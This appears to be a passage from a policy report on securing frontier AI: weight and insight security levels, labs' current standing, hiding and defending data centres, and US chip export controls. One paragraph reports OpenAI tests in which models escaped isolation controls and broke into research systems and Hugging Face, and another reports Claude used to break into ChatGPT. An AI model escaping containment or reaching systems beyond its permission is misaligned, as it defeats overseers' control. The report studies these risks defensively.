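The limit does not protect insights. A page of notes describing a training method is a few kilobytes and would get through in a fraction of a second, and a researcher could also remember the method and explain it in conversation. The only way to protect something so small is to reduce the number of people who know it, which is why insight security interferes so much more with daily work.

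### What SL5 would require

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded the following year, is trying to make it possible. Its members include security staff from frontier laboratories, data-centre operators and government specialists. The group wants laboratories to be able, from 2028 or 2029, to move to SL5 within about six months of deciding to, but it does not want them all to move now.

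The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, contains 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, staff security and supply chains. It supplements NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US government agencies already use, so that a company familiar with the catalogue can see what is new. The draft, version 0.1, is deliberately incomplete. It covers measures that take years to prepare, mainly buildings, hardware and staff vetting, and leaves for later those a company could add quickly.

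In the design, models that need SL5 are kept in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Only approved and digitally signed code can run in an enclave, and hardware restricts what leaves it. Each enclave occupies a single site, and larger transfers between sites use encrypted disks. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, a question the design leaves open.

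The chips are harder to secure. An SL5 accelerator must keep the weights secret even from the computer it is plugged into, in case an intruder controls that computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs generally don't protect against attackers with physical access to the hardware. Chip designers have to build in such features before manufacturing begins, so a laboratory that wants them in 2029 has to request them years earlier.

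Thiergart and colleagues and both RAND teams think companies may not manage all of this alone. The draft standard and the two RAND reports point to these places where the government might have to help:

- Staff vetting. A private employer can use only the records and interviews that the law allows it, which may not be enough to catch an agent whom a foreign service has prepared. Classified contracts, shared information or a new law could give companies more.
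- Encryption between sites. The strongest encryption devices, which the NSA certifies, are available only to the government and its contractors.
- Trusted chips. The Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme could supply some components, but it too is closed to companies without government contracts.
- Secure buildings. The draft lets a company's own chief security officer certify its sites. The authors aren't sure how much that is worth compared with government accreditation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that construction and accreditation may take years and need official coordination.

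Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, went further in 2025 with *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes that the White House coordinate a national programme lasting two to three years. It would cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and security operations. The Pentagon's research agency would pay for tools that find or remove flaws in code. Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using the methods of a real foreign intelligence service, which commercial testers cannot copy. After a feasibility study and small pilot sites, the government would build and own full-scale SL5 data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and run them in partnership with companies.

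The case for spending public money is that companies have too little reason to spend their own. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model to use in a future war, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security while its competitors don't may also fall behind them. Nevo argues that preparing for SL5 need not slow anyone down, because the government and companies can develop the tools without using all of them. That seems right for research and pilot sites, but it is less convincing for full-scale data centres, because chips age quickly and a site kept in reserve for several years in case of an emergency would need new ones.

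SL5 may also arrive after the models that most need it. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with a laboratory that is close to automating AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. On the present course, SL5 will probably not arrive before that point, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

### Where the laboratories stand

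In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. The estimate was a personal judgement based on dealings with the companies.

The latest outside assessment is not much better. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of the two companies. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied their security, said they were "not even fully" there. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems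 Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3.

Anthropic's own documents don't contradict this. In a risk report published in August, Faisal writes, the company admitted that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use previously unknown flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that standard. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness, so its admission is stronger evidence than the leaked rating. It also suggests that Anthropic objects more to how RAND reached its conclusion than to the conclusion itself.

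OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, in tests of hacking ability, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of its research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and this does not mean they could have reached the weights. But an AI agent on the internal network is in much the same position as a disloyal employee, and SL3 is supposed to stop disloyal employees. OpenAI now wants governments to require developers to secure their systems.

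The companies' published promises were modest when Nevo reviewed them in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI's framework contained no specific security commitments for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Since then the companies have been hiring people from US intelligence to defend against state espionage. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

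Outsiders can check some of these claims much more easily than others:

| Claim | Where it comes from | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory has promised a certain level | Its published framework | Yes for the promise, no for whether staff keep it |
| Anthropic's safeguards don't cover state attackers | Its own risk report | Anyone can read the admission, but not test the safeguards behind it |
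| OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3 | Unnamed people, through the Financial Times | No, without access to internal systems |
| OpenAI's models broke out of isolation | OpenAI | In part, since Hugging Face could examine its own systems |
| A public product has a particular flaw | Independent testers | Yes, until the company fixes it |

Independent testing works for the systems that outsiders can reach. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reported that in September 2026 participants in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT. But outsiders can't check the facts that matter most for theft, such as how many people can access the weights, whether hardware enforces the limit on outgoing data, and whether forgotten copies exist. An official or investor who wants to know a laboratory's security level has to send in an auditor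 with full access rather than rely on a published framework.

### What security costs research

The measures up to SL2 are ordinary good practice and cost little. The restrictions become noticeable at SL3, although defence contractors already work under similar ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the restrictions at SL4 and SL5 to change how a laboratory works.

Slower work is probably the biggest drawback. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas, which compartments are designed to prevent. Thiergart thinks the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" in this industry. In an SL5 enclave, researchers could not try out code interactively on a model's weights, since each piece of code would first need testing and signing. Insight level 4 also rules out AI coding assistants that run on another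 company's computers. A frontier laboratory can use its own model instead, but a smaller one might have nothing as good.

At insight level 4, staff would follow strict rules on foreign travel, work remotely only from approved places, report certain relationships, and submit publications for review. Level 5 would end remote work on protected insights and may include living quarters on site. Researchers who can choose between employers may go elsewhere, and Thiergart doubts that leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely companies can monitor their staff.

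The third drawback is the loss of foreign researchers. Thiergart writes that an extremely high proportion of the technical staff are non-citizens, that companies could not replace some of them, and that American security clearances are too slow for the industry. The SL5 draft leaves open how to screen them. Excluding them would remove one route for foreign intelligence services but create another, because researchers who lose their jobs could take what they know to a rival. Screening people individually and giving each of them access to fewer secrets seems better than a rule based on nationality.

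A laboratory can compare these costs with the benefit by putting both in months:

expected benefit = fall in the yearly chance of theft × months the theft would save the rival

Suppose a theft would save a rival eight months, and strict compartments would cut the annual chance of theft from 50 to 20 percent. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4 months a year. Compartments that slow research by a tenth would lose the laboratory 1.2 months of progress a year and be worth having, but if they slow it by a quarter, the loss would be three months and the laboratory would do better without them. These figures are invented and cannot settle the matter, but a real decision requires estimates of the same two quantities, the expected loss from theft that compartments prevent and the research time they take up. This is also why experts who agreed about both the threat and the slowdown could still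 disagree about what to do. For weights, the calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, which justifies more protection than the lost lead alone.

### Matching levels to assets

With the current evidence, a reasonable set of choices might look like this:

| Asset | Strongest attacker to stop | Level | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model that free open-weight models nearly match | Criminals and insiders | SL3 | Fewer staff with direct access |
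| Weights of an unreleased model that is very good at hacking | Standard state operations | SL4 | Limits on output, special hardware |
| Weights of a model that could automate AI research | Top-priority state operations | SL5 | An isolated site, and perhaps no public sale |
| A technique the laboratory will publish within months | Opportunistic hackers | Insight level 2 | Very little |
| The few techniques behind a lasting lead | Standard state operations | Insight level 4 | Compartments and travel rules for a small group |

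The strictest rules apply to few people, which keeps costs down. The right level of security also falls over time. Once competitors have an equally good model, a laboratory can protect its own less strictly, unless the model would still be dangerous in the hands of criminals.

The laboratories cannot yet provide SL4 or SL5, so for the second and third rows they must either accept the risk of theft or delay training the model until they can. RAND generally advises completing one level before starting the next, and OpenAI and Anthropic apparently have not finished SL3. But for measures that take years, such as secure buildings, chips with the right features and a system for vetting staff, RAND advises starting while the lower levels are still being finished.

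## Keeping training sites secret and protected

Spies and saboteurs have to find a data centre before they can attack it, so a government might try to protect its most valuable models by hiding the sites that train them. A site's owner could hide its existence, its location, what it is training, and its defences. Outsiders may know that a site exists without knowing where it is, for example if sales records show that a company owns 100,000 chips but not which building they are in. They may also know roughly where a company's sites are without knowing how many exist. Amazon names the 39 regions where it runs data centres but doesn't usually disclose how many it has, according to Fortune (2026).

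| Secret | Can the owner keep it from residents and the press? | From a rival state? | From staff and contractors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site exists | During planning, but rarely once building starts | Only if the site is small | No |
| Its location | During planning, but rarely once building starts | Only if the site is small | Not from those who work there |
| What it is training | Yes | Usually, unless the rival has an insider or gets into the network | From those whose work doesn't require it |
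| Its defences | Yes, apart from fences and guards | Partly, since suppliers and contractors know some details | Partly |

### How visible a site is

The usual unit for comparing sites is the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power demand of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts and cites a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than that. This range is a 70 percent interval, and it is probably too low because the estimate misses many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals can also draw 10 megawatts day and night, as can many of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified. An analyst who finds such a load in a power company's records therefore can't tell from the load alone that it is an AI site.

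The larger a cluster is, the fewer other facilities use as much power. On the same basis, 100,000 chips need 100 megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates 150 to 200 megawatts, because it counts all the networking equipment and allows for newer chips that use more power. The largest AI sites are now gigawatt-scale. One gigawatt would run between half a million and a million H100s, or supply roughly 900,000 American homes.

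| H100-class chips | Power | What outsiders can usually detect if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Little, since many ordinary buildings look similar |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Most sites, from their cooling equipment |
| 100,000 | 100 to 200 MW | Nearly all sites, especially during construction |
| 500,000 to 1 million | About 1 GW | The site, its power supply and often its owner |

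Satellite images can reveal a 10-megawatt data centre because its chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. A site of that size needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are rare on small buildings, but may occupy only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one test of image-recognition software, in which the software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than a public researcher can.

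Chip purchases reveal who owns AI chips better than where the chips are. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. Epoch's public tracker of data centres, which draws on permits, company documents and satellite images, covers sites with only 15 percent of the chips. The others are not necessarily hidden, since Epoch looked only for very large sites.

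Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 chips are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. If a state tries to hide them, they can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Hidden sites of this size matter more as algorithms improve, because a developer then needs fewer chips to reach a given capability.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking AI chips from the factory over searching for secret buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, whereas a search would have to rule out thousands of data centres that have none. Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites, each less conspicuous than a single large one. But tracking that starts today would still require finding the millions of chips already sold.

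None of these methods reveals much about what a site is training. Changes in power use can help distinguish training a model from running it for customers, but they don't identify the model or its purpose. To learn that, a rival would need an insider or access to the network.

### Underwater data centres

Some researchers have worried that a state could escape detection by training models under the sea. Small underwater data centres exist. Microsoft ran 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than one percent failed, but Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial modules off Hainan.

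Teague and colleagues considered whether anyone could train a frontier model this way with 100,000 H100s. Existing undersea cables could supply the power, and seawater would cool the chips. The main obstacle is repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one every half hour. Many of these faults require someone to unplug, clean or replace a part by hand. The researchers think a state could work around this with a lot of spare equipment, but the project would be slow and expensive, and would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than efficiency.

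A working underwater site would be hard to find. The sea usually disperses the heat before a satellite could measure it at the surface, and neither cameras nor radar can detect equipment 30 metres down. An underwater microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the site, which usually means inside the other country's territorial waters. The hum of the transformers is also much like that of a wind farm or a ship's generator.

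An underwater training site would be most visible during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables the site would need. Its sealed hulls would come from shipyards that satellites can watch, and ships would keep returning to make repairs. Teague and colleagues therefore consider an underwater site less likely than a hidden one on land. Their figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, since nobody has built anything close to this size.

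### Los Alamos and its spies

The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a secret national project. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how the US government built Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, in the mountains of New Mexico in 1943. The town did not appear on any map. Families arrived under code names, and officials gave the scientists cover stories and monitored their contact with the outside world. Staff could discuss their work only with close colleagues. The whole project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked their backgrounds.

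These measures kept the laboratory hidden from Germany and Japan, but Soviet agents were working inside it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team in 1944, gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the plutonium bomb. The Americans had relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, volunteered independently, so Soviet scientists could check his information against Fuchs's. David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed on sketches through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the American design. Historians often estimate that the spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

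The attempt at secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Analysts today could draw similar conclusions if well-known AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing or left their jobs without saying where they were going.

The most important lesson for AI is that hiding a site does not protect it from people who already work there. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted scientists to know only what their own work required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, held regular meetings across groups because he thought the work would suffer without them. Those meetings helped the scientists build the bomb, but the openness also helped Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who were passing secrets to the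 Soviet Union. A secret AI project would also have to choose between restricting what its staff know and letting them share ideas across teams.

Much else has changed since 1943, when there were no satellites and the government could ask newspapers to keep quiet. An AI laboratory now needs permits, outside investors, a very large supply of electricity and engineers who could easily work elsewhere. A company that sells access to a model also gives outsiders a way to distil it, a risk the bomb's designers did not face because they never had to let the public use the bomb.

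The Soviet Union had to build reactors and factories before it could use what Klaus Fuchs told it about the atomic bomb, whereas a thief with enough chips can run stolen model weights immediately. Fuchs's information was more like algorithmic insights than weights, and secrecy like that at Los Alamos protects insights least.

### Gladstone AI's findings

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security, made the best-known public assessment of whether American data centres could withstand spies and saboteurs. Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year on the assessment, *America's Superintelligence Project*, and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, laboratory staff and data-centre builders. In November 2024 they visited one data centre with a team of former special forces and intelligence personnel to look for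 weaknesses.

One former special forces soldier said that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The authors conclude that $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion site for more than six months. Much of the danger comes from the wait for spare parts, since some important components are on back order for years. The authors add that cheap additions to the building would block the simplest versions of the attack.

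They also learned of two incidents, described in Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a leading American technology company's AI data centre. In the other, an attack on a single component would have shut down a similar site for months if it had succeeded. OpenAI said that separate claims about its own weaknesses "appear outdated". Greg Allen, an outside expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, agreed with the general point, noting that criminal gangs had already got into Nvidia's systems and that Chinese intelligence is much more capable.

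The evidence has serious limits. Gladstone visited only one site, and most of its sources are anonymous. It sensibly removed the technical details from the public version, so outsiders can't check the cost of the attack or say how many other sites have the same weakness. They also can't check the two incidents without knowing the companies or dates. Gladstone offers no public proof for its judgement that all frontier laboratories are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party, and its advisory work gives it an interest in the subject seeming urgent. The claim about long repairs is the most credible, because events in the Gulf have since shown that a damaged data centre can be out of action for more than six months.

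### Chinese-made parts and shared buildings

Even a hidden, well-guarded site may contain equipment made by a rival. Harris and Harris write that most American transformer substations contain Chinese components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. They also worry about baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server and keep working when it is switched off. They expect Chinese intelligence to target ASPEED, the Taiwanese company that makes about 70 percent of these chips.

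A part might contain a hidden flaw, though its origin alone is not evidence that anyone has tampered with it. China might also delay shipments when an American site most needs a replacement, which would require no sabotage and would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary shortage. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, draws on 21 experts and also recommends moving production of these parts to more trusted places. That would take years, but in the meantime an owner can keep spares and buy from several suppliers.

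The US Commerce Department drafted a rule to restrict the sale of Chinese equipment to American data centres. Shah and Feldman (2026) write in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that the Trump administration shelved it in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing after a dispute over rare earths.

Shah and Feldman are mainly concerned with colocation, in which several companies rent space in one building and share its power, cooling and network connections. More than 90 percent of public data centres work this way, although they have only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. An American company's servers may be next to those of a Chinese company, which Chinese law can require to help China's intelligence services. A tenant or maintenance contractor could plant a listening device or swap a part, and flaws in shared software sometimes let one customer see another's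 data.

The paper gives no example of a Chinese tenant stealing a model in this way, and the largest training clusters generally have their own buildings. The risk is probably greater for smaller developers and for copies of a model that serve customers abroad. Landlords rarely disclose who their other tenants are, and this secrecy increases the risk. A developer could insist on knowing before it signs a lease.

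### The Gulf and Iran's attacks

American companies have been planning very large sites in the Gulf, where energy is cheap and governments have money to invest. The biggest is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, part of a campus planned for five gigawatts. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) identifies several risks of building abroad. Local law may compel a company to hand over data, and a host country could use its control of the site as leverage in a dispute. The site may also be within range of enemy attack. Google, which builds data centres, funded the work through its charitable arm, though the paper does not promote foreign sites.

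On 1 March 2026, in response to American strikes, Iran attacked targets in the Gulf with drones and damaged three Amazon data centres. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that drones or missiles struck all three. But Amazon said that drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike nearby damaged the one in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The strikes caused structural damage and cut power to the sites, and water from the fire-suppression systems ruined more equipment. Banks, payment services and delivery apps across the region stopped working.

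Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the Bahrain site was attacked deliberately because it supported American military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its computing on Amazon's cloud, but nobody has established publicly whether the strikes affected it. Kahn reports that the strikes are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a war.

At the start of April, Iran reportedly hit Amazon's Bahrain operations again, a day after its Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) attributes that claim to Iranian state-linked media, so it deserves caution.

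The lasting damage is better established. Amazon said at the end of April that repairs would take months, as Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reported. In mid-September it still could not restore the Bahrain facility or one of its zones in the Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some customers lost their data permanently.

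These were general cloud sites, and nothing suggests that anyone was training a frontier model in them. But the attacks show that an unpublished address gives little protection, since Iran hit the sites even though Amazon does not normally disclose how many data centres it has. A training site would be larger and easier to find. Its chillers, generators and transformers stand outside, and an attacker can disable the whole site by hitting them, without damaging any chips.

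An owner can protect a training site by reinforcing buildings, putting equipment underground, jamming drones or installing air defences. Brookings considers these measures expensive and possibly unreliable against a long campaign with many cheap drones. Storing copies of the weights elsewhere would let a developer resume work after an attack, but each copy must also be guarded against theft. Backups would not replace destroyed chips, which is a reason to spread compute over several sites.

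### What secrecy costs

Secrecy about data centres often harms local residents first. Companies that want to build one commonly ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, and may apply for permits through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. Residents then learn who is building the site, and how much water and power it will use, when it is late to object. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, officials went to court in 2021 to avoid giving a newspaper the figures for Google's water use, which they called a trade secret. They gave up the next year, and the records showed that Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water. That figure mattered a great deal to the people who shared the supply, and would have been of little use to a foreign intelligence service.

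Appeals to national security could make such secrecy easier to defend. Citing anonymous former officials, Harris and Harris write that Chinese entities secretly fund environmental groups to delay data centres through lawsuits, and they want limits on litigation. Even if this is true in some cases, residents have real reasons to object to noise, pollution and higher electricity prices, and several American counties have already suspended new data centre construction. Keeping more information from residents would probably increase the opposition.

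Secrecy also weakens outside oversight. IAPS points out that most AI companies have no duty to report break-ins, and that OpenAI did not tell the authorities about the 2023 breach of its messaging system. One former researcher told Gladstone that laboratories try to stop staff from talking to the government. Harry Truman learned the full story of the Manhattan Project only after he became president in April 1945, by which time Stalin had been receiving reports on it from spies for years.

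The third drawback of secrecy is that it makes agreements between states harder. If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size, but neither could rule out that the other had a hidden site with 100,000 chips, each would have a reason to build one of its own. Inspections could reduce the suspicion, but Scher and Thiergart note that governments would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into data centres that run classified networks. Such an agreement becomes harder as more military work moves into the same buildings as frontier training.

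### Declaring a site and keeping its defences secret

A government can disclose some of the four secrets and keep the others. It could declare that a site exists, where it is and roughly how many chips it has, but keep its guards, network design and suppliers secret. The United States and Russia did something similar under the START treaties, telling each other where their missile silos were without having to reveal their launch codes.

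Information about what a site is training is harder to handle, because a treaty partner would want to check it and the owner would want to keep it secret. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that the owner confidentially declare its models, data and code through systems that let a verifier test the claims without taking a copy. Security features in the chips, or separate monitoring devices, could then confirm that the declared work accounts for all the computing. Many of these tools don't exist yet or have had little testing.

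Methods that rely on people are available sooner. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, with satellite images only as a supplement. Large projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. These methods may become less reliable, because a state could use a smaller and more loyal group, and AI may soon do much of the work that now requires many engineers.

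A declaration also can't prove that its list of sites is complete. It makes the declared sites easier to inspect, but finding undeclared ones still depends on chip records, satellites and informants. Inspectors might learn about a site's defences, so the parties would have to agree beforehand which rooms and equipment inspectors could see.

Declaring the largest sites would give an attacker little help, because any state able to attack them can already find them. Declaring a site with a few thousand chips could help an attacker more, because its location may be unknown. A sensible rule would therefore require owners to declare sites above some size, perhaps 100 megawatts, to the public, and smaller ones in confidence to their own government. The threshold for an international agreement would probably have to be lower and fall over time, since developers will need fewer chips to train a dangerous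 model.

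## Restricting chips and remote computing

Chips are easier to stop at a border than stolen files or ideas, so since October 2022 the US government has limited which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. It has revised the rules nearly every year, often because companies had found a legal way around the previous version. In November 2026 it extended the rules to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

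### How a chip control is built

Officials who write a chip control must decide how powerful a chip has to be before the rule covers it, and which destinations, buyers and uses require a licence. They must also decide how to judge licence applications and catch violators, and any of these decisions can leave a gap in the control.

BIS, the US export-control bureau, sets the threshold mainly by total processing performance (TPP):

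TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. A designer can get round a threshold by making a chip that falls just below it, as Nvidia has done more than once for Chinese customers. Officials can also choose the wrong measure. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of only about 2,400, but its memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed largely determines how quickly a model can generate responses.

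BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Smugglers can evade restrictions on listed countries by ordering through an unlisted one. A longer list makes this harder, but it also burdens honest buyers and irritates allies.

Rules about buyers can name particular companies, as BIS does on its Entity List, or cover every company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a listed country. Naming companies is slow, and the owners of a listed company can register a new one within days. A rule based on headquarters covers foreign subsidiaries but may miss a Chinese start-up that moves its head office to Singapore. Rules about use depend on what the seller knows. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of a prohibited use, so a seller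 can't avoid liability simply by not asking. But a customer who lies convincingly may still get the chips.

BIS may review licence applications with a presumption of denial, with a presumption of approval, or case by case, so a licence requirement does not always amount to a ban. Case-by-case review lets officials consider the details, but it also lets an administration loosen or tighten the policy without changing the rule. Exporters may also make false declarations to meet licence conditions.

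Export controls are hardest to enforce after the chips are sold. BIS can fine an American exporter or refer it for prosecution, but it needs the host government's cooperation to inspect a data centre abroad. BIS's main threat against a foreign company is to cut off future supplies.

### From the first controls to the H200 licences

The October 2022 rule required a licence to export chips to China if they exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of the links between chips. It also restricted chipmaking tools. BIS later said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or manufacture advanced chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the computing speed of its best chips but had slower links.

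In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, so both chips came under control. It added a measure of performance per square millimetre, to stop sellers from packaging several small chips together, and extended the licence requirement to more countries and to Chinese companies' foreign branches. Nvidia then designed the H20. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (December 2024) targeted China's own chip production by restricting high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.

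A week before President Biden left office, the government tried to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, required licences worldwide, with quotas for most countries and easier terms for close allies. It also controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. Chip companies and foreign governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

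Policy on direct sales to China also changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20, but by August the administration had agreed to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200, with 25 percent going to the government. Supporters argued that without these sales Chinese developers would switch to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

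BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the H200 decision into general policy in January. Applications to export chips to China moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X falls just under the TPP limit. Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay American customers' orders, an independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen remote users. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. This cap is loose, since if American customers had bought a million H200s, sellers could apply to send China 500,000, enough for five clusters of 100,000 chips.

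Under the January policy, a Chinese company that wanted H200s in Shanghai could get a case-by-case review, but BIS would presume denial if the company wanted to install the same chips in its own building in Malaysia. If it rented them from a Malaysian owner, it generally needed no licence.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

Renting chips remotely was legal because BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS has not reversed that decision. Instead, its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November and in effect three days later, controls the shipment of chips to data centres that will rent them out.

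Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre in any country now needs a licence if they know the data centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Sites that share work over a network count together. The law firm advises companies to send BIS comments on the threshold and on how to add up the chips before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

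DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024. The 760 H100s allowed under the 12 million threshold could do that in about five months, but they would need more than four and a half years to supply the roughly 31 million chip-hours used for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. The threshold therefore prevents a Chinese laboratory from renting enough unlicensed capacity at one site to train a frontier model, but it leaves room for experiments, smaller models and a modest service for customers. Satellites are also unlikely to identify a cluster this small.

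The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the sale. The other main provisions are:

- Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.
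- Commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, do not count towards the remote-computing restriction.
- Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or stricter chip licensing.
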